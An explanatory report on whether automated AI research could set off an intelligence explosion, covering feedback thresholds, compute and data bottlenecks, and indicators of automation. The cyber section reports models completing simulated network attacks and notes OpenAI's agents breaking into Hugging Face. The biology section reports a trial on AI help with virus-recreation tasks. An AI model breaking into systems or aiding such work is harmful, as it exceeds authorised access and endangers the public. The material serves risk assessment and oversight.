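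With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if doubling efficiency at least doubles research effort. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate what each point has actually added by using two models' scores and a staff survey. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared alongside Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the gain since then, they use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported for Mythos Preview. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point. This puts the loop's strength at about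 0.56, so it would have to become about 1.8 times as strong to sustain an acceleration.

### How fragile the 9% figure is

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. The figure also covers only the work that people do, which is just part of what research requires. They cite a separate METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. An uplift of 1.4 times over 16 points is about 2% per point, roughly a seventh of the threshold.

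Much of the disagreement about how far the loop falls short comes from this one input. Someone who thinks the loop must become five to ten times stronger could accept the rest of the calculation and believe only that the true uplift is between about 1.3 and 1.6. A reader who trusts the estimate from Anthropic's staff would conclude that the loop is already more than half as strong as it needs to be.

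The threshold is uncertain too. One of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, counting the entire process of building a model. If research inputs still grew threefold, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7% per point, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. But if research inputs have recently grown faster than threefold while algorithms kept improving at their old pace, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

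Companies' spending provides another way to estimate the second link, without relying on surveys. Older research on the trade-off between training and inference implies that one extra ECI point helps about as much as running 15–30% more copies of a model. But extra copies help only with the part of research that automated researchers do. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on running them indicates how much they contribute. Even at the top of the 15–30% range, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running automated researchers before one point raised research effort by 15%, and at the bottom of the range no share would be enough.

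Cunningham and colleagues think the actual share is probably still low compared with spending on people and experiments, but they have almost no data on it. The share may be changing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though from an unknown level. The research on the value of a point is also out of date and combines separate studies of different models.

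Because the gain per point has been rising, a company could cross the threshold while its average gain per point was still well below it. In their note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The pace of progress also cannot establish whether AI labour will outrun diminishing returns. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, develops a similar model with a "reproduction number", which compares the extra research productivity from better AI with the growing difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later generations. In his basic model, more money or more people speed up progress without changing this number, so progress can be rapid while the number is below 1 and look ordinary just after it passes 1. On this view, METR's finding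 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is compatible with a number above or below 1.

A loop that passed the threshold could also fall back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of model-building more than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose a training process has two steps that need equal amounts of computing, and AI removes almost all the computing needed for one of them. The total roughly halves, but further work on that step gains almost nothing. Some parts of model-building are also close to their limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

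### Software and hardware together

A feedback loop too weak to accelerate by itself may still do so if it strengthens another. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) study connected fields of research in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* Chan and colleagues report the paper's finding that automating both software and hardware research quickly enough could in principle cause an explosion, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. The paper uses "explosion" in the strict mathematical sense, in which quantities such as research labour become infinite.

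Suppose that 1% better software makes software improve 0.6% faster and hardware 0.5% faster, while 1% better hardware makes hardware improve 0.6% faster and software 0.5% faster. Neither field can sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.6 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, and progress in both accelerates. Davidson and his co-authors generalise this with a matrix, a table of numbers that records how strongly each field affects itself and the others. Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of these effects, is above 1.

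Cunningham and colleagues apply the same method to a feedback loop that includes money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. In principle, this loop could accelerate AI progress even if algorithms never improved. They say the loop already operates within individual companies, though investors still provide most of the money that AI companies spend.

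These wider loops make an acceleration more likely but slower, because they depend on factories, data centres and returns on investment. Governments would therefore have more time to notice a combined software and hardware explosion than one driven by software alone, unless software had already passed the threshold by itself.

Burtsev applies similar mathematics to the links between companies. Researchers change jobs, read each other's papers and use the same tools, so one company's improvement can speed up another's work. He shows that improvements could reinforce each other across the industry even if every company's own reproduction number were below 1. An estimate based on one company, such as the 9% for Anthropic, could therefore miss part of the feedback.

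## Whether compute, data and training time set the pace

Even when r is above 1, progress can accelerate only if extra researchers always have something useful to do. But a company with millions of automated researchers would have a fixed stock of chips for testing their ideas, a limited supply of data, and training runs that last for months. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues leave compute and data out of their calculation of a tenfold acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* likewise does not cover the conditions under which a shortage of training or experimental compute would prevent an explosion.

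### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory looking for a better battery has ten testing rigs, and each test takes a week. It then hires ten times as many chemists. If they queue for the rigs, the laboratory still completes ten tests a week and learns little more than before. Labour and equipment are then *complements*, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. But if the new chemists can work out in advance which materials will fail, the laboratory learns more from each test, and labour is a *substitute* for equipment.

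AI researchers run experiments on chips to test their ideas, and these experiments use much of a company's computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the final training runs of its models used only 10%.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. With equal weights for experimental compute (C) and research labour (L), the standard formula is:

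research effort = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of C × L. The table gives the increase in research effort when labour grows and compute stays fixed.

| | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 (substitutes) | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| σ = 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| σ = 0.5 (complements) | 1.98 times | Just under 2 times |

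With σ at 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the research effort. The exact limit depends on the weights, but there is a limit whenever σ is below 1. Progress on a fixed stock of chips could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find as the field advanced. That is fairly implausible, because even a fixed staff of human researchers could then produce an explosion.

### Evidence from four companies

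In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. They compared each company's staff numbers and compute with wages and the cost of renting chips.

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If a company can easily replace labour with compute, it buys so much more compute that labour's share of its spending falls, but if it needs the two in fixed proportions, labour's share rises because the same amount of compute per researcher costs less. Labour's share fell in the data, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

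Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Their baseline version counts raw computing, which assumes that a test of a given size was as informative in 2024 as in 2016. But researchers may need tests nearly as large as a company's largest models to learn what works in them. The alternative version therefore counts how many experiments the company could run at close to that size. If the price of computing halves while training runs become ten times as large, each of these experiments costs five times as much.

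By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet labour's share of spending fell. The companies paid the higher price instead of replacing experiments with people, which suggests that the two are complements. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

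Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs, though the two sources may have defined research and training differently. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it could distort both results if the true ratio changed. The alternative version is more sensitive to such changes because it effectively treats the number of large experiments a company could run as constant.

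The baseline result is fragile too. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks gave qualitatively similar answers, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just low enough to make labour and compute complements.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast, mainly because of AI assistance rather than faster growth in training compute. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, which would mean that extra research labour, including AI assistance, achieves nothing by itself. However, a σ of 0.5 would allow a doubling, so the finding does not rule out a limit just above today's pace.

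Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest cheaper versions of the randomised experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed. A company could vary the number of AI agents instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Whether small experiments are enough

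The usual reply to the compute argument is that researchers can learn about large models from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size gives a reliable answer, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model but point out that a one-time gain does not change whether an explosion can happen, because the number of experiments is then fixed again. To remove the limit, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests.

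Chan and colleagues think that more research could plausibly improve these extrapolations. They also say that software progress could reduce the compute each experiment needs, that researchers could switch to less compute-intensive methods, and that some advances need no experiments at all. Reducing the compute per experiment helps less if tests have to grow with the largest models. An algorithm that makes training ten times more efficient reduces the compute needed for a given test, but it also lets the company train a far more capable model, which may need a correspondingly bigger test.

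Chan and colleagues cite scaling laws as evidence that extrapolation already works. These are formulas for how a model's performance improves with its size, data and training compute. An influential version from 2020 was useful but overstated how much of any extra compute should go into larger models rather than more data. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original tests. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate that the corrected version, known as Chinchilla scaling, made training 3.7 times more efficient at the scale of 2023.

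Gundlach and colleagues also found that many algorithmic gains appear only at large scale. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of that gain, they removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

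Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers of various sizes with LSTMs, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a low standard of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold advantage. Together, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for just over ten of the almost twelve doublings in efficiency that they could explain.

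An automated researcher that tested ideas only on small models might therefore reject an advance as important as the transformer, because its benefits would look modest at that scale. Some past progress also came from using existing ideas at larger scales, and that kind of progress would stop if companies stopped adding chips. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains larger and larger transformers, all with the same extra improvement. Its algorithms seem to get 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but they do not improve at all after the first year when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size.

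These results come from tiny models, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the argument that small tests can mislead itself depends on extrapolating from small tests. Its main conclusion holds under moderate changes to the measured trend, but it leaves out everything since 2023, including most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, had found that changes in how performance scales with size made a negligible contribution. That result came from fitting formulas to historical models, which differ in many ways at once, so the controlled comparison is better evidence on this point.

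Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a leading company could still run large experiments on its existing chips, but only a few at a time. The search for new designs would therefore be slow, and millions of automated researchers would have to agree on which ideas to test.

### Data that models can and cannot produce

Language models originally learned mainly from internet text and from examples written by experts. According to Chan and colleagues, after 2028 the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Experts may also struggle to write useful examples for a system better than they are.

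Developers can get around a shortage of training data when a computer can check a model's work, because the model can then learn from its own attempts through reinforcement learning instead of from human-written examples. A company can produce as much of this data as its compute allows, so a shortage of data increases demand for chips.

Much of AI research suits this method, but some checks take far more time and compute than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checks take little of either, such as in making finished models run more efficiently, and less in designing new kinds of model. If a check takes ten minutes, an agent can learn from about 50,000 attempts in a year. If each check requires training a large model for three months, it can learn from only four. It could run more attempts in parallel, but each would need its own chips. Feedback can be slower still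 in fields such as biology, where it comes from the physical world.

Automated researchers could also make better use of existing data. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2024 study that claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency from a better dataset, although most of the older web datasets in that study were within a factor of three of one another. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument from *Algorithmic progress in language models* that most algorithmic advances let developers get more out of the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck. They found hardly any estimates of what companies spend on data, which makes the argument hard to check.

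The shortage could be more serious for skills that no automatic test can score, such as choosing a research question. Ord warns that performance in such areas may level off even with unlimited compute. A company has records of which questions its researchers chose in the past, but far fewer than it has examples of code that passed a test, and nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

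### How long each round takes

Even with plenty of chips and data, each round of improvement takes time. To show why this matters, Ord uses a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. The speed of computers had been doubling every two years, and Solomonoff imagined that AI systems took over the research behind this trend. After the first doubling, they would think twice as fast and so need only one year for the next. The one after that would take half a year, and so on:

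2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Computing speed doubles infinitely many times within four years, so it becomes infinite at the end of the fourth year, which is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, however fast the researchers think.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time taken with no minimum | Time taken with a three-month minimum |
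|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 times | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 5 | 32 times | 3 years 10½ months | 4 years |
| 10 | About 1,000 times | A day and a half short of 4 years | 5 years 3 months |
| 20 | About a million times | Two minutes short of 4 years | 7 years 9 months |

The two versions are identical for the first four rounds. After that, the version with a minimum grows exponentially, doubling four times a year, and never reaches infinity.

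Growth can still be faster than exponential if each round multiplies the speed by more than the last one did. Suppose every round takes three months, and the first doubles the speed, the second multiplies it by four, the third by eight, and so on. The speed rises about 1,000-fold in the first year and about 67-million-fold in the second. This growth eventually outpaces every exponential, but the speed is finite on any date because only a finite number of rounds have taken place.

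Ord proves that an explosion in the strict sense requires two conditions. The rounds must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited time, and the gains from all the rounds must add up without limit. If the rounds last two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on, each equal to two years divided by the number of the round, they still add up to an unlimited time, so even enormous gains would not produce a strict explosion. If the rounds shortened as in Solomonoff's series, a small fixed gain from each would be enough.

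Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of improvement takes could shrink towards zero. Some loops in AI research take seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software that connects it to its tools, but these affect only a small part of the process and would soon run out of improvements. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would accelerate as machines replaced people, then settle at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off.

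A minimum length for each round does not rule out an intelligence explosion in the looser sense of years of progress in months. If AI research went ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress even without further acceleration. But long rounds make this harder. Algorithmic efficiency has been rising about threefold a year, so with four rounds a year, a tenfold speedup would require each round to make algorithms about 16 times more efficient.

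### The length of training runs

The longest step in a round is usually training a new model, which can take three months or more. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models, in a sample of 38, had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It also estimated that runs of more than about nine months (range 6 to 14) are not worthwhile, and that developers would reach this limit in around 2027 (range August 2025 to September 2029).

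Training runs beyond a certain length are a bad investment because a competitor can start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish first. Faster progress should therefore make runs shorter. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) used the same reasoning to put the limit at 14 to 15 months. The more recent figure of about nine months matches a simple rule in which the longest worthwhile run, in years, is one divided by the combined growth rate of algorithms and hardware. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the rule would give a limit of about one month.

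The length of today's training runs is therefore partly a choice. But a one-month run on the same chips uses only a ninth as much compute as a nine-month run, so the company would depend on better algorithms to make up the difference. AI has also helped to shorten training directly, though the first gains were small. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries reduced a language model's training time by 1% in 2025, which would save about a day in a three-month run.

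Developers can also avoid repeating the main training run by improving the same model through post-training. Reasoning models, which developers train to think for longer before answering, are the best evidence that post-training can achieve a lot. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth a tenfold increase in compute for the main training run, or about two years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate of threefold a year. However, reasoning models cost much more to run, so a company could afford fewer automated researchers.

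No one has shown that developers can repeat such a gain every few months on the same underlying model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far post-training and more efficient training can go, and they know of no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold back an explosion. Epoch AI's figures do not separate post-training from the rest, so they cannot show whether it has shortened the loop. A company can start a new run before the last one ends, but the new run begins without help from the model still in training.

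### No effect, a delay or a ceiling

A shortage of data need not slow work that a computer can easily check, provided the company has enough chips. It would delay work with slow feedback. It could also limit how good AI systems become at skills that nobody can score reliably, which might include the research taste that full automation requires.

Training time is more likely to delay progress than to cap it. It rules out infinite capability in a finite time but allows very fast growth. If training each generation of models took at least three months, a company would need at least a year to produce four generations. Post-training could improve each generation in the meantime, so counting new models might greatly understate the pace of progress.

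Compute could have any of the three effects, depending on how well labour can substitute for experiments. If it is a good substitute (σ above 1), a fixed stock of chips does not prevent an explosion, and whether one happens depends on r. If σ is 1, an explosion is possible but needs a higher r. If labour and experiments are complements (σ below 1), research effort reaches a ceiling. The company could still get a large one-off speed-up before reaching it, but progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

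More chips would raise that ceiling, but adding them takes time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a best guess that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between deciding to invest and having the chips. It projects that this would delay a trillion-dollar computing cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. If compute is the bottleneck, the pace of automated research would therefore depend on how fast chips can be made and computing clusters built.

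## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other work

Even if compute, data and training time allowed AI to improve very quickly inside a company, the effects outside would depend on what else the improved systems could do. A system that could run an AI laboratory might also be able to design drugs, break into computer networks and manage companies. Its developer could then use it in all these fields almost at once. If it were good only at AI research, someone would have to teach it each new job, which would give governments time to respond. The argument for strategic surprise is much stronger if that time is short.

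### Two views from the CSET workshop

Toner and colleagues report that some workshop participants thought it obvious that a system able to automate AI research would succeed at many other tasks too. Others thought it would fall far short of what other fields need unless someone paid to gather data and adapt the system to each field.

Skill at AI research could carry over to other work because forming hypotheses, testing them and learning from failure are useful in any science, and a system that could improve AI could also work on its own weaknesses. But chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades without becoming useful for anything else. Although AI research is much broader than chess, it still takes place on computers and often gives quick feedback, so skill at it may not carry over to work that lacks these features.

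The disagreement turns largely on three concepts:

- *Sample efficiency* is how well a system learns a new task from limited data. A new employee may understand how a company handles complaints after seeing ten of them, whereas a system with low sample efficiency might need thousands.
- *Serial experimentation* is trial and error in which each result helps to determine the next experiment. In many fields, even the best experts cannot solve a problem by thought alone.
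- *Last-mile data* are the real-world data a system needs to do one particular job well. OpenAI, for example, has engineers who work directly with customers, and some of them worked with farmers in Iowa during a project with the machinery maker John Deere.

Better sample efficiency reduces the need for last-mile data, but it does not make an experiment finish sooner. Simulations and automated laboratories can speed up experiments in some fields, and artificial data can sometimes make up for poor sample efficiency. Toner and colleagues also point out that current AI systems do not build up skills over time as people do. These systems can use only what was in their training data or what someone gives them for the task. A model that spent a year in a hospital would not become a better hospital administrator unless its developer trained it on what happened there.

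### Cyber operations

Breaking into computer systems requires many of the same skills as AI research. Most of the work involves reading and writing code, and an attacker often learns within seconds whether an attempt has worked. Developers can build practice networks cheaply, so they can quickly run one experiment after another. Data specific to the target matter more in an attack on a particular organisation, which may have unusual software and staff who respond.

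AI systems have improved at cyber tasks about as fast as at software engineering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and compares their results with how long experts need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% success had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using METR's data, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

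Two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than the cyber trend predicted. Mythos Preview succeeded every time at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, so the tests were too easy to show its limit. AISI also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results understate what they can do.

AISI's longer tests simulate attacks on whole company networks. A later version of Mythos Preview completed one, a 32-step attack, in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

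These simulated networks had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which is evidence that AI systems can also get into a real company, but one incident does not show how often they would succeed.

The similar trends also do not prove that models gain cyber skills just by learning to code, because the companies may have trained them specifically on cyber tasks. Even if cyber skills need separate training, a company with automated researchers could probably close any gap quickly if practice takes few resources and feedback takes seconds. The lag in this field could therefore be very short, which makes the question less important for governments.

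### Drug development

Designing a molecule on a computer is similar to AI research, but testing whether it helps patients is not. Chan and colleagues think progress in fields such as biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback than AI research does.

Suppose developing a drug takes four six-month rounds of experiments, and each round depends on the results of the last. The project then takes two years. A hundred laboratories could test more molecules in each round, but they could not start the second round before the first had finished. A more capable AI system might choose better experiments and need only two rounds, which would save a year. But it could not shorten a clinical trial by making a disease progress faster.

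There is little direct evidence on whether AI systems that are good at AI research are also good at developing drugs. But a randomised trial provides evidence on the related question of whether AI's knowledge of biology helps people in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks attempting tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, in versions without the usual filters on dangerous biology, while the other half had only the internet.

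Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

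The models did well on written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues looked for reasons they had not helped more. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

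The trial is weak evidence against a large effect, because so few people finished that it would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The models it tested are also out of date. In addition, a company with automated researchers would have them direct trained scientists or robots instead of novices.

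AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts using AI are almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. This is compatible with the trial's results, because someone can have a good plan and still fail to carry it out. Together, the results suggest that AI can supply written knowledge well before it can supply practical skill.

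### Running a business

AI systems can already do a lot of the work in a business, such as writing software and drafting documents. Running a business also involves what Toner and colleagues call "messy" tasks, which have vague goals, require a lot of context, depend on other people or have results that are hard to measure. Sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples, is very important for such tasks because a company may enter a new market or replace its main supplier only once. A company can test a new price online in a day, but it may need a year to find out whether customers want a new product. Much of the last-mile data is private, and some exists only in employees' heads.

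Standard tests are a poor measure of this ability. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, covers hundreds of tasks from 44 occupations. But Toner and colleagues note that it gives a model only one attempt at each, so it does not show whether the model could learn about a company over time or improve its work through several drafts.

Surveys of companies have found little effect from AI so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years. This does not show that AI lacks the necessary skills, because many companies may not yet have learned how to use it, and for most of the period the models were much weaker than today's.

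Software is a better test because programmers adopted AI early and AI does their work well. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of AI tools.

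| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

Most of the gain disappears before the software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, making them strong complements. With equal weights, the formula used earlier for compute and labour implies that even unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by only 26% if human effort there stayed the same.

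More new apps are appearing in major app stores, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used new apps during the apps' first three months. The apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways that the study's matching did not account for.

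Some of the work people do in software requires knowledge from other fields. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) describes an AI agent whose code passed its numerical tests, but the physicist supervising it found a physically invalid calculation. A system trained to pass tests might make many such mistakes in fields where the tests are incomplete. Reviewers also appear to be more cautious about AI's work. Research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that they accept a smaller share of the changes that agents propose than of those that people propose.

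### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues show how AI could keep getting better at improving AI without a matching effect on the economy. They divide AI's abilities into narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which produce economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research, so progress in algorithms can accelerate even if broad capabilities improve slowly.

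Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from a given improvement in algorithms. Suppose that each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by 15%. If broad capabilities always gained the same amount from a 1% improvement in algorithms, their growth rate would also rise by 15%. But if that gain shrank by 19% with each doubling, their growth rate would fall by about 7% each time (1.15 × 0.81 ≈ 0.93), even though algorithms were improving faster and faster.

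The gain could shrink in this way if larger models were enough to surpass people at improving algorithms but a lack of data held those models back in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

They also acknowledge that the division is too simple. Narrow capabilities would probably include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and most programming. AI might then solve famous mathematical problems and help discover new materials through computational chemistry, while making slow progress in less self-contained fields. AI's rapid improvement at cyber tasks fits this pattern. The laboratory and business evidence is harder to interpret because it also reflects how well people use AI.

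A narrow acceleration would bring in less money than a broad one, because fewer customers would have a use for the new systems. If compute were a bottleneck, having less money to buy it could slow AI research itself.

The lag could also end suddenly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to improve its benchmark scores might discover much more sample-efficient algorithms, which would let AI systems keep learning while they work. Such systems could quickly learn office jobs that previously required a lot of last-mile data. Drug development would still have to wait for experimental results, so the lag there might last for years.

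## What would show that automated AI research is under way

In the broad sense, automated AI research is already under way, because AI systems write most of the code at leading AI companies. It is harder to tell how close those companies are to full automation, whether AI is speeding up progress, and whether an acceleration would sustain itself. These questions need different evidence, because a company could hand almost all its research to AI systems without progressing any faster, or progress faster only because it had bought more chips.

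### Three families of indicators

Toner and colleagues group the possible evidence into measures of broad capabilities, benchmarks of AI research tasks, and signs of what is happening inside AI companies. They recommend collecting all three because reliable indicators are hard to find and each has different weaknesses.

To do most research, an AI system would probably need broad capabilities, such as finishing tasks that take people months, handling messy tasks with vague goals, and learning new facts and skills on the job. Improvement in these capabilities could give early warning of automation, and would suggest that AI was becoming more useful outside AI companies. But only the first has an established measure, METR's time horizon. Existing tests include few messy tasks because clean ones are easier to set and mark, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well AI can do the work that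 is hardest for it.

Benchmarks of research tasks are more direct. RE-Bench contains seven research engineering problems, and PaperBench tests whether a model can recreate published AI papers. Anyone with access to a model can repeat such tests, and they can give early warning because a system has to be able to do a task before a company can rely on it for that task. However, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways that scores can mislead. A model may have seen the problems in training, the result may depend on the software around the model, and a test stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right.

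Benchmark results can also support different conclusions about how close full automation is. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. There is no common scale for combining these results, so a person's estimate depends on which tests they trust.

Signs inside companies reflect real work. They include how a company divides its research budget, whom it hires, how large a task its staff will delegate to AI, and how long it uses a model internally before releasing it. But companies may not want to share this information, or may record it inconsistently. It may also come too late, as it would if AI sidelined a company's researchers before the company changed its hiring. Toner and colleagues single out two signs as especially valuable and feasible to collect now: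 the pace at which training methods improve, and researchers' own impressions of which work still needs a person.

### Why the hardest tasks may give little warning

Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research as a ladder. Higher tasks generally take longer, draw on more information and require more experience.

| Rung | Typical tasks | What a test could measure | Benchmarks known in January 2026 |
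|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy and leadership | Setting directions and priorities, coordinating work | Running a whole research campaign | None |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, drawing lessons from them | Finding ways to improve another model | None |
| Conducting experiments | Writing the experiment, gathering and analysing data | Completing an experiment correctly | A few |
| Engineering | Coding, debugging, managing chips | Fixing or speeding up code | Several |

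Full automation requires AI to succeed at the hardest research tasks, but there may be little measurable progress on those tasks until shortly before it does. People outside a company could watch scores on easier tasks rise for years and then have very little time to respond when AI succeeds at the hardest ones.

Realistic tests of the upper rungs are hard to build because they need training code, data and records of past experiments. Companies keep this material private, and a model may have trained on anything public. Such tests are also slow. Suppose it takes six months to find out whether an AI system chose a good research direction, and time horizons double every three months. Time horizons will have doubled twice by then, so the result will describe an outdated model.

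As a partial solution, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly AI climbs the ladder from engineering to experiments, ideation and leadership. If AI systems mastered experiments a year after engineering, and ideation six months after that, leadership might follow soon. But two intervals are a weak basis for a forecast, especially as the rungs overlap. For example, designing a large software system can be harder than running a simple experiment. Sceptics also argue that choosing research directions differs in kind from coding. If so, the time AI took to climb the lower rungs would be of little use in predicting when it would reach the top.

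Researchers have since tested parts of ideation. Anthropic compared its models' proposed next steps with those of its staff, and P-Zero Research tested research taste on questions with verifiable answers. These tests cover individual judgements, not the hundreds of connected decisions a research leader makes over months.

### What companies could measure

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 metrics, most of which require a company's cooperation. Some track how much research AI does and how fast it progresses. Others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

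One of the more informative metrics is how researchers spend their time. Software could record how much of the day they spend writing code, designing experiments, directing AI systems and checking the results. A large shift towards directing and checking would be strong evidence of automation. However, the software would miss thinking done away from the computer, and new company priorities could also change how people spend their time.

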